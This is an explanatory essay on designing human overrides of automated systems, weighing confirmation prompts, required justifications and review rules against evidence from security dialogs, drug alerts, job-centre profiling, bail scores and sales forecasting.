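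People can click through a confirmation step out of habit even if they rarely see it, when it looks like other messages they often dismiss. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs and dismiss a routine notification after each one. Each participant saw a single security warning, after either the first picture or the fifteenth. When the warning resembled the notification, the share of people who clicked through it rose from about a quarter after the first picture to nearly half after the fifteenth (an odds ratio of 2.6). There was no such rise for warnings that looked quite different.

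Participants responded to an unfamiliar image, a yellow duck, about as fast late in the task as early on, so tiredness does not explain the result. Vance and colleagues concede that people may also have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. Still, an operator who sees dozens of routine pop-ups a day may reflexively click "Yes" on a confirmation step in the same style the first time it appears.

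Reflexes like this form at modest rates of use. In *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues asked people to choose between two options. The correct option appeared first in a random position, then each option stayed in the same place, and then positions were random again. In the laboratory, 19 people completed 80 trials in each phase. On phones, dialogs interrupted people's ordinary use about five times a day for at least 22 days per phase, and the analysis covered 12 people.

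| Average response time (milliseconds) | Random positions | Fixed positions | Random again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1,158 | 722 | 1,184 |
| Phones | 2,488 | 2,105 | 2,409 |

People answered faster once they could respond to the position instead of reading, and the gain disappeared when the positions changed. Varying the positions did not make people more accurate. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.4% when the change in positions broke the habit, and on phones it did not change significantly. Moving the "Yes" button around therefore makes operators slower, but the delay does not mean that they are reconsidering the command.

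Changing a warning's appearance has better support. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that slight changes to the look of warnings led people to heed them 20 percent more of the time, in research that combined brain, eye-tracking and field data. In a control room, the buttons would have to stay in the same place, since an operator in a hurry relies on finding them there.

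### From security dialogs to control rooms

These experiments tested prompts that people see before taking a risky action, such as installing unknown software. None tested the confirmation of an override, so applying their results to overrides is an inference. That inference is most plausible for safeguard bypasses, where "Yes" is also the risky answer.

For a protective override, "Yes" is usually the safe answer. An operator who habitually presses twice loses little time, but the step then catches few accidental presses. The people most at risk are those who don't know a second press is needed, like the Camry driver who pressed the power button several times without holding it down.

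In a 2000 report, the NRC noted that there were relatively few empirical studies of soft controls (on-screen controls that work through software) in industrial processes, and it listed confirmation messages among the topics that needed more research. The 2020 guidelines still cite that report as their source on confirmation.

The guidelines nevertheless make a reasonable case for extra steps. The NRC recommends that actions with potentially serious consequences require deliberate effort, such as several steps or a stiffer button. A stray movement is unlikely to complete several steps, and having to stop and check can interrupt the automatic behaviour that produces slips. But the NRC warns that people can leave out steps or perform them in the wrong order. It tells designers to weigh the delay from a confirmation step against the consequences of the errors the step is meant to prevent.

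Confirmation is well suited to a monthly procedure at one process plant, where operators update the values that a protection system uses to determine when to shut the plant down. They type the new values into a table that also shows the permitted minimum and maximum and the current value, so a misplaced digit stands out. They then open a separate page and transfer the values in a series of deliberate steps, and they can cancel at any step. The extra steps make sense because an undetected error could leave the protection too weak for a month, and nobody is in a hurry. Operators also check each value against the limits and the current value instead of just clicking "Yes".

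In Geo SCADA Expert 2022, a program for supervising industrial sites, whoever sets up the system can choose which actions require confirmation. Schneider Electric's *Action Requests that Require Confirmation* gives the example of an operator who overrides the state of a point named "Switch 1" to "Power Off". The server activates the override only after the operator selects "Yes", and an operator who chose the action by accident can select "No". The manual page contains no data on how often operators cancel.

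### What the step saves and what it costs

Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how often it catches an accident, how often it obstructs a genuine override, and how much harm an accidental or obstructed override does. Suppose that operators at a group of plants press override controls 1,000 times a year and that 2% of the presses, or 20, are accidental. If a confirmation step catches half of the accidental presses, it prevents 10 accidental overrides a year. Suppose also that 1% of the 980 genuine presses, or 9.8 on average, arrive too late or never take effect because of the step. If each of those failures does 5 units of harm, the step causes 49 units of harm a year.

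If an accidental override costs 1 unit, for instance because someone merely has to restart a pump, the step saves 10 and loses 49. If it costs 100, the step saves 1,000 and still loses 49. In general, the step pays for itself only if

accidental presses × share caught × cost of each > genuine presses × share obstructed × cost of each.

With these figures, the confirmation step's benefit equals its harm when an accidental override does 4.9 units of harm, about the same as obstructing a genuine one. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

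| Case | Cost of an accidental override | Cost of an obstructed genuine override | Saved per year | Lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents are cheap | 1 | 5 | 10 | 49 |
| Accidents are expensive | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 49 |
| The same, but habituation cuts the share caught to a tenth | 100 | 5 | 200 | 49 |
| Both are expensive | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 4,900 |

The figures are invented, and the least certain is the 1% of genuine overrides that the step obstructs. Counting "No" answers would not measure that rate, because the count would mix accidental presses with genuine overrides that someone gave up on. The ordinary delay matters much less, because four extra seconds on each of 1,000 presses a year add up to just over an hour, almost all of it harmless.

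A well-designed emergency stop belongs in the first row or the last, which is consistent with ISO's requirement of a single action. An accidental stop usually means some lost production, while a late one can mean a lost hand. Alarm suppression is more likely to belong in the second or third row, because an accidental suppression may go unnoticed for weeks and delaying an intentional one by a few seconds rarely matters.

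The GO lever at Nagoya is a harder case. Pressing it gave the automation a command and was not an override, but the same trade-off applies. A prompt might have caught the first officer's accidental press, which started a sequence that killed 264 people, but a pilot who has to abandon a landing close to the ground cannot stop to answer one. When an accidental press and a delayed command can both be deadly, a designer should look for a way to prevent accidental presses without delaying deliberate ones.

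### Preventing slips without a prompt

Physical design can prevent many accidental presses without adding a step, as with the shroud that ISO allows around an emergency stop. Designers can also space controls apart, give them distinct shapes, colours and labels, or make a critical button stiffer than its neighbours, so that operators can tell them apart. A hinged cover is less suitable for an emergency stop, because lifting it is a second action.

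A touch screen can also help prevent mistaken presses if its buttons act when the finger lifts off instead of when it lands. NRC recommends this design because laboratory studies and operating experience showed that buttons that act on contact are prone to accidental activation. An operator who touches the wrong button can slide the finger away before lifting it, and the correct button still takes only one press.

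Wrongly entered numbers need other remedies. The NRC describes a chemical plant operator who wanted to lower a temperature from 982 to 980 degrees Fahrenheit but typed 908 and pressed Enter. The control system shut valves abruptly and reversed the flow in part of the plant. Arrow buttons that change the value in small steps make a large accidental change less likely, and a limit on how fast the system responds gives the operator time to correct it.

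A limit of this kind can also help when the operator makes no slip. At another plant, an operator shutting down in an emergency deliberately set a flow controller to zero. A 12-inch valve closed so abruptly that the pressure surge tore a pipe off a distillation column. The operator would have answered "Yes" to any confirmation prompt. A valve that closed a little more slowly might have saved the pipe, but designers have to make sure that a protective override still acts fast enough to protect people.

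Undo lets people correct slips that a confirmation prompt didn't prevent, because they often recognise a slip only after they see its effect. Norman recommended making actions reversible for this reason. But the NRC considers undo commands generally unsuitable for controlling a plant, since a sudden reversal can upset the process further. Because people come to rely on undo, the NRC advises that any system offering it should make it consistently available, and that designers should still try to prevent and detect errors.

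Many protective overrides are easier to reverse than most plant commands. If the storage tank downstream is full, the chlorine operator can undo an accidental stop before consumers notice, so the plant can stop immediately and show the confirmation prompt afterwards. The pump stops, the outlet valve closes, and the screen then shows what has stopped and offers a restart. If the operator doesn't respond, the plant stays stopped, so a missed prompt reduces production but does not prolong the overdose.

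The reverse order, in which the system accepts a command but waits before carrying it out, suits safeguard bypasses. The NRC describes systems that work this way, which gives the person time to reconsider. At the chlorine plant, a request to silence the low-chlorine alarm could take effect after two minutes, with a countdown and a cancel button on the screen, and the alarm would keep working in the meantime. The NRC thinks deferral fits information handling better than plant control, where a late command can do harm. But a short delay in removing a protection seldom does harm.

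Designers could go further and block a dangerous command altogether. NRC advises against blocks that people cannot override, unless there is a clear safety reason for them, because a normally undesirable action is sometimes the only one that works. Its 2000 report cites a Boeing 727 that fell thousands of feet after hitting turbulence. The pilot lowered the landing gear, which procedures forbade at that speed, and the drag helped the pilot regain control. A mechanical lock against lowering the gear at high speed could prevent damaging slips on other flights, but it would have kept this pilot from using the gear to recover.

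## What happens when people must justify an override?

A person can answer "Are you sure?" without thinking, but usually has to think at least a little to give a reason. Trials in medicine and studies of job centres and courts give some support to defenders of justification requirements and some to critics who say the requirements discourage necessary overrides.

### How a required reason raises the bar

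Filling in a form takes time, and in the 60-second chlorine example a 20-second form was enough to make the override too late. Even when nothing is urgent, each form leaves a clerk with a queue less time for the next client.

An override also exposes the person to blame. If the chlorine operator stops the pump and the instrument turns out to have been right, the log shows a needless stoppage under the operator's name, with a reason that a manager can criticize. If the operator lets the controller run and the town gets too much chlorine, the log shows a controller fault. The operator is most exposed when acting only on a suspicion, which looks weak as a written reason. The air traffic controllers whom Dekker and Woods studied found it hard to justify stepping in early for the same reason.

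A form that appears only when someone overrides makes overriding look abnormal, which some designers want. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, explain the psychology behind a prompt that asks doctors to justify unnecessary antibiotics. They expected it to suggest that good doctors don't prescribe these antibiotics, to open the decision to colleagues' judgement, and to make not prescribing the default. People tend to stick with defaults partly because doing so takes less effort, and partly because they regret a bad result more when they caused it by acting than when they did nothing.

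Some invented numbers show what this does to a decision. The chlorine operator sees a 20% chance of an overdose that would do 50 units of damage, so the expected harm of letting the controller run is 10. Stopping the plant costs 4, so the operator should stop it. Now suppose that the form and the risk of blame cost the operator personally 8. The operator overrides only if

expected harm > cost of stopping + personal cost of overriding.

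The bar for overriding has risen from 4 to 12, so the operator lets the machine run. The operator used to act on an 8% chance of an overdose and now waits for a 24% chance. People still override obvious faults, but they stop making early overrides based on moderate suspicion, which often leave the most time to prevent harm.

The implied message that overriding is abnormal can have the same result without burdening the operator. If the form persuades the operator that the controller is nearly always right, the operator's estimate of the chance of an overdose may fall from 20% to 6%. The expected harm is then 3, less than the loss from stopping.

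Requiring a justification can be useful when an override bypasses a safeguard. An operator who silences a tiresome alarm gets some quiet, while the town bears the risk. Having to justify the override makes the operator less willing to take that risk on other people's behalf. Most of the medical evidence concerns overrides of this kind, in which a doctor sets aside a warning.

### A near-absolute block on two drugs

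Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial that they and their colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals and published in 2010. They assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to two groups. In one group, the ordering software refused the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter one particular reason, that the antibiotic was for preventing a type of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already normal practice.

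The block appeared 194 times, and in 57% of those cases the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, compared with 13.5% of 148 cases in the comparison group. The effect weakened after the first three months, but the groups still differed at the end.

The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because of delays in treating four patients, which the investigators linked to the block. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the block had affected only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had such a delay. At the start, the same board had doubted whether it was ethical to deny the block to the comparison group.

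The trial's main measure could not have revealed the problem, because a clinician who needed the drug and gave up counted as a success. The investigators found the delays only because they looked for them separately each month. They could not say whether the bleeding that the block prevented outweighed the harm of the delays. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Of these, 58 reported better prescribing but only 11 examined what happened to patients, so similar delays could easily have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

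Because the groups were assigned at random, workload and trust in the software are unlikely to explain the difference between them. But the block combined a strongly worded ban, a phone call and a short list of accepted reasons, and the trial can't show which of them mattered.

A second trial by the same group suggests that merely requiring a response does little. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group of clinicians had to respond to the alert, and the other saw a standard alert that they could ignore. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the standard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

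### A reason that colleagues can read

Persell and colleagues' antibiotic prompt was much milder than the Philadelphia block. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a cold, influenza or acute bronchitis, an alert summarised the guideline and prompted the doctor to type a reason in their own words. The software added the reason to the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. A doctor could leave the box empty and still prescribe, but the software would then note in the record that the doctor had given no justification. The alert did not appear for patients with certain other illnesses, for whom the guideline might be wrong.

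Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested the prompt for 18 months in 47 practices with 248 clinicians. They randomised whole practices so that all doctors in a clinic would see the same system. In practices with the prompt, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because every clinician had joined a study of antibiotic use and taken a short course on the guidelines. The prompt therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 18-point drop in the practices that used it.

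The effect faded after the prompt disappeared. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, found that a year later the rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in those practices had risen to about 10%, close to the 12% in the control practices. The rate was still about 6% in another group of practices, where doctors had received emails comparing their prescribing rates with those of the best performers. The prompt seems to have changed what doctors did while it was there, without giving them a lasting habit.

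The trial shows that requiring a written reason can reduce bad overrides even among busy doctors, since workload was presumably similar in both sets of practices. It doesn't show whether doctors thought harder, wanted to avoid typing or didn't want colleagues to read a poor excuse. *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature*, which covers clinical decision support software, classifies the prompt as increasing both effort and social influence. Doctors could also have avoided the prompt by recording a diagnosis that did not trigger it.

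Trials of antibiotic prescribing for children also fit this pattern. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review, found that measures that included accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than communication training or digital tools alone.

### When the reason becomes a formality

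Requiring a reason achieves little if people can enter anything. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined two and a half years of drug alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. The software issued 4.4 million alerts, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. For each override, the doctor had to choose from a menu, which was followed by a free-text box.

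| What doctors gave as the reason | Share of 4.2 million overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| Other menu options | 18.6% |
| Free text | 0.3% |

The option doctors chose most often indicates only that they overrode the alert, which the system had already recorded. Doctors chose no reason for another 37.7% of overrides, so about 81% of the records don't explain the override. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were nonsense, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

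Doctors had good reason to treat the menu as an obstacle. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered for inpatients, and 80% of all alerts concerned duplicate drugs. One prescription could trigger several of these if the doctor had to combine tablets of different strengths to reach the right dose. Two pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overridden alerts and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate, so doctors mostly had to explain sensible decisions.

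The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether doctors would have overridden even more alerts without the menu. But a 95% override rate does show that the menu didn't deter them much. Meeker and colleagues' prompt differed in almost every respect. It appeared for only a few diagnoses, asked doctors to justify their decision in their own words, and showed the justification to the doctors' colleagues. Later designers have tried to keep such prompts rare. For example, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges*, the protocol of a trial on opioid prescribing, limits them to patients at elevated risk and to three kinds of prescribing decision.

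### Poland's job centres

In the medical trials, the designers wanted fewer overrides, but in a Polish system for sorting unemployed people, overrides were supposed to protect people from the machine's errors.

From 2014, job centres scored each unemployed person on 24 questions. The software filled in 8 answers from existing data, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 after an interview. The score put the person in one of three profiles, which held 2%, 65% and 33% of people, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. People in the third profile lost access to most regular support and had no right of appeal. The counsellor could change the result but had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change.

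Using ministry figures, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles. About half (49.3%) had used the option at least once, so they knew it existed. At that rate of change, a counsellor with 234 clients, the national average in 2014, would have changed one or two profiles if each client were profiled once.

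Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this reluctance partly to the typed justification, which took time to write and which the ministry could inspect. This fits the raised-bar model, but the study can't measure how much of the reluctance came from the requirement. Every job centre had the same rule from the start, so there was no comparison group of counsellors who could change a profile without justifying it.

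Time pressure is another plausible explanation. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question, and in 2015 most interviews took no more than 4 minutes. A counsellor who hardly knows the client has little basis for disagreeing with the score, whether or not a form is required. Short interviews also leave less time to fill in the form, so the two causes reinforce each other.

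Trust in the score is a less convincing explanation for staff's reluctance to override it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Individual counsellors may not have shared their offices' views. But *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews and documents, also found that staff were critical of the algorithm and still reluctant to override it. It attributes the reluctance to policy and to how the offices were run. A later paper on the same system, *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), adds professional norms and the technology itself as causes.

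The score did need correction. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards, with unreliable data and a formula fitted to prior assumptions.

The low override rate also leaves out much of the counsellors' judgement. They decided how to word each question and which of the fixed answers came closest to what the client had said. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor recorded "too much competition" for clients whose main problem was having no address. Such choices affected the score but needed no justification and were not recorded as overrides. Requiring justification only for official overrides may therefore lead people to use their discretion where nobody can review it.

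The government decided to scrap the system for a different reason, after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have defined in law which data the tool could use.

### Judges in Kentucky and police in Spain

People with more authority than a job-centre counsellor may not mind giving a reason for an override. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether a defendant could go free before trial. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges had to record a reason for departing from it. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their bail decisions markedly at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. The economist Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode the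 default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

Fear of blame may explain the contrast with Poland. A judge who follows the default and releases someone who then commits a violent crime can expect public criticism, and Kentucky's judges have to win elections. Few people will criticise a judge for detaining a defendant who would have done no harm. Overriding the score was therefore safer for the judge, and recording a short reason took little effort. Neither study measured fear of blame, so this is a conjecture. The law introduced the compulsory score, the default and the recorded reason together, so its early effect on bail can't be attributed to the reason alone.

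Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. Officers can override the estimate only by raising it, which increases protection. The *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the Eticas Foundation, reports that officers keep the automatic score in about 95% of cases. This could reflect excessive trust, overwork, fear of having to defend a change, or general agreement with the scores. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison group of officers working under different rules.

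Removing the form might not be enough to improve decisions in any of these settings. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. If an officer cannot tell which scores are wrong, making overrides easier will lead to more changes but not necessarily better ones.

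### When accountability improves judgement

Psychologists have also found that having to answer for a decision can make people less deferential to a machine. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report, and they less often followed its advice when better information contradicted it. Making students answer for other parts of the task, such as their speed, did not have this benefit.

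This seems to contradict the Polish experience because the students and the counsellors were accountable for different things. The students had to account for their accuracy whether or not they followed the aid, so checking it was the best way to avoid embarrassment. The counsellors had to account only for changing the score, so their best way to avoid trouble was to leave it alone, and checking it could only have given them reasons to change it.

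Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that it encourages careful thinking when people learn they will be accountable before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached the decision. When people know the audience's view, they tend to adopt it.

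A doctor who has to justify an antibiotic for a cold knows what colleagues will think, because the alert has just summarised the guideline. Some of the improvement that Meeker and colleagues measured may therefore come from conformity rather than better reasoning. Conformity does no harm when the guideline is right for the patient, but counsellors in Poland who conformed were accepting the result of a faulty score.

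The Skitka experiment is also limited because its participants were students with no career at stake and their session was short. Clerks who have to justify themselves every day may get used to it, as the Riyadh doctors did.

### Lighter ways to get a reason

Few organisations will want to stop recording the reasons for overrides, because the case for doing so is strong. Designers can keep most of the benefit while reducing the burden on the person who overrides, although trials of such designs are scarce.

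The most important change for a protective override is to let people act first and explain later, so the form doesn't delay the stop. People still know they will have to fill it in, however, and may still fear blame. For a safeguard bypass, letting people act first can lead to overuse. Hospital drug cabinets have an override that lets nurses take a medicine before a pharmacist has checked the order. Several studies in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review, found that nurses used it more than necessary, in some cases because of queues at the cabinet.

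The system already holds much of what a justification form asks for. Software can save the sensor readings, the controller's commands, the alarms and the contents of the screen for the few minutes around an override. At Glassford, such a record would have preserved the false zero. The record spares the operator from reconstructing events from memory and is harder to falsify than a typed account, but it can't capture what the operator heard, smelled or suspected.

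With one tap on a short list of reasons, a doctor can record what they plan to do next. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a blood pressure alert for kidney patients that offered doctors five reasons for overriding it. Of 742 overrides, 283 were marked "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", 188 "will review chart" and 179 "will discuss with patient". All three reasons describe a next step, unlike the most popular option in Riyadh. Only 81 overrides were marked "other".

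Samal and colleagues' alert also shows why the tap should be optional. Doctors had to deal with the alert before they could open the patient's chart properly, and one used the comment box to demand its removal. Another 182 responses (14.6% of all alerts) were "remind me next visit", which needed no reason. Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have used it as a workaround. Making reasons optional will leave gaps in the record, but gaps are less misleading than false reasons. Because no one could skip the alert, the study does not show how many doctors would volunteer a reason.

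None of these measures removes the imbalance of blame. To do that, an organisation has to review decisions to follow the machine at the same rate and by the same standard as decisions to override it. Suppose a job centre makes 1,000 decisions, of which 6 are overrides. If managers review all 6 overrides and nothing else, a counsellor can avoid review by following the score. If they review a random 5% of all decisions, they read about 50 cases, and the counsellor's choice does not affect the chance of review.

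The earlier threshold can show how these designs compare. Let the operator's personal cost of 8 consist of 3 for the form and 5 for expected blame. A review of followed decisions adds a personal cost to letting the machine run, and this lowers the bar:

bar = cost of stopping + personal cost of overriding − personal cost of letting the machine run.

| Design | Personal cost of overriding | Personal cost of letting the machine run | Bar | Does the operator act on an expected harm of 10? |
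|---|---|---|---|---|
| No form, no review | 0 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Form, and review of overrides only | 8 | 0 | 12 | No |
| Automatic record, and review of overrides only | 5 | 0 | 9 | Yes, just |
| Form, and equal review | 8 | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Automatic record, and equal review | 5 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Blame only for letting the machine run | 0 | 5 | −1 | Yes, and also when there is no harm to prevent |

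With an automatic record and equal review, the bar returns to 4, the level at which the operator weighs only the harm against the losses from stopping. The last row is roughly the position of a Kentucky judge, if the conjecture about blame is right. In that row, the operator stops a machine that is working properly, because only failing to stop it can get the operator into trouble.

Equal review takes more work than reviewing only the overrides. In the job-centre example, managers have about 50 cases to examine instead of 6. Reviewers also have to judge each decision on what the person knew at the time. If they look only at cases that ended badly, colleagues will still see operators blamed for reasonable stops that turned out to be unnecessary.

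## When should an override be made harder?

Automatic records and equal review reduce the personal burden of overriding, so people will probably override more often. This helps only if most of the additional overrides are right. Researchers in several fields have compared overrides with later outcomes, or with what experts would have done, and found that many were wrong.

### How often people override wrongly

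Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a car-parts retailer whose software flagged products for removal from particular stores. Merchants could override the software and keep a product on the shelf. For each of about 4,400 products, roughly 15% of stores were randomly chosen to follow the software, and the rest followed the merchant. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on products with mature or declining sales. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for software to analyse, while a merchant may know why customers have started to buy it.

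Sales forecasters also override their software. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies in Britain. Planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the software's forecasts. Some changes were so small that planners seemed to make them mainly to show they were doing their jobs. Across the three manufacturers in the study, the changes reduced the average error by a modest 3.6 percentage points.

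Larger changes were better than small ones, probably because a planner needs a good reason to risk a large one. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, counted how often the manufacturers' planners moved a forecast in the right direction:

| Size of the change | Forecast raised | Forecast lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 55% | 63% |
| Above the median | 74% | 79% |

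Planners were also too optimistic. When they lowered a forecast, the average error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%, but when they raised one, it grew from 29.1% to 39.6%. The 2006 figures imply that a ban on raising forecasts would have produced an improvement of about 9 points, averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, which is more than double the 3.6 points they achieved. Fildes and Goodwin put the improvement under such a ban at more than 20 points, but that seems to be the gain on the lowered forecasts alone.

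At the fourth company, a retailer, overrides looked worse than they were. Forecasters' upward changes doubled the average error in predicting sales, from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shop from running out, while the software was estimating likely sales.

Overrides of drug alerts are harder to judge because a reviewer has to decide what the doctor should have done. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For alerts about interactions between two drugs, it ranged from 0% to 95%. These ranges probably reflect differences in alerts and reviewers' criteria as well as in doctors' judgement. Only five studies examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to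 more harm.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) judged 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in Boston primary care to be appropriate. This frequently cited figure may be too low for prescribers in general, because the sample was eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. It may also be too generous, because whether an override is sensible often depends on what the prescriber does next. For 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed monitoring in only 43 of these. The share falls to 43% if only overrides that were both appropriate and followed by the right action are counted.

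About 90% of judges in one US city made worse bail decisions than the algorithm that advised them whether to release or detain each defendant, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). It summarises *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct expected if the judge had released the same share by following the algorithm. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm apparently did so by using relevant information it lacked, such as whether the defendant had a drug problem.

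*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites an assessment in which more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

The best evidence that people can override well comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on a child-welfare hotline there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and from August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time the tool miscalculated some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated them and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the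 families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still see the original records, had time to read them, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The study could not separate these factors, and many of the scoring errors were small. Still, its results make it hard to defend the general conclusion that people override badly. People seem to override well when they have information the machine lacks or has got wrong, and badly when they are reacting to noise, optimism or the previous case.

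### Why the average does not settle the design

Like a confirmation step, any added step is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. If it stops the same share of right overrides as of wrong ones, this happens when

share of overrides that are right < cost of a wrong override ÷ (cost of a wrong override + cost of stopping a right one).

The table applies this to three overrides, with invented costs.

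| Override | Cost of a wrong override | Cost of stopping a right one | The step is worthwhile if the share of right overrides is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the chlorine plant | 1 (a pause while the tank supplies the town) | 100 (the overdose continues) | 1% |
| Keeping a product that the software would drop | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Silencing the low-chlorine alarm | 100 (undisinfected water goes unnoticed) | 1 (a false alarm keeps sounding) | 99% |

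If 68% of overrides were right in all three cases, the added step would be a good idea for the alarm but a bad one for the other two. For the plant's stop button, it would be a bad idea even if operators were wrong nine times out of ten. This is because a needless protective override usually causes a pause, while a needless safeguard bypass can kill someone. Designers should therefore make it easy to move a system towards its safe state and harder to move it away.

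How often overrides are right matters most when a wrong override and a missed one do about equal harm. Decisions about stock and sales forecasts are roughly like this, since too much stock and too little both lose money. The studies of merchants and planners are therefore good reasons to restrict their overrides, but weak evidence about emergency stops. There is far less evidence on how often protective overrides are right, but whether to make them harder rarely depends on that.

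Drug alerts fall between these cases, because blocking a necessary drug can also harm a patient, as the delayed treatments in the Philadelphia trial showed. If a wrongly overridden alert does 100 units of harm and a wrongly blocked prescription does 50, the threshold is 67%. That is almost the same as Slight and colleagues' 68.2%, so a uniform obstacle would do about as much harm as good. A pharmacist who examines each case does better, because the pharmacist stops a larger share of the wrong overrides than of the right ones. If the share stopped is four times as high among wrong overrides as among right ones, the threshold rises to 89%.

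The software that Slight and colleagues studied made warnings about drug interactions harder to override when the danger was greater. If an interaction was life-threatening, the prescriber had to discontinue one of the drugs. If it was serious, the prescriber could proceed after choosing a reason, and less serious interactions produced a notice that did not interrupt. Allegheny County made only one kind of override harder. Workers could investigate a call with a low score on their own, but they needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call that the tool had flagged for mandatory investigation. They still investigated only 66% of flagged calls, and 57% of the calls that the tool had flagged by mistake. The approval rule therefore did not stop workers from overriding the tool, but there was no comparison group to show how many good overrides it prevented.

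### Where stopping is dangerous

The rule is simple to apply when "off" is safe. "Off" is not safe for an aircraft, a ventilator or a power grid, so the designer has to identify the safe state before deciding which override to make easy.

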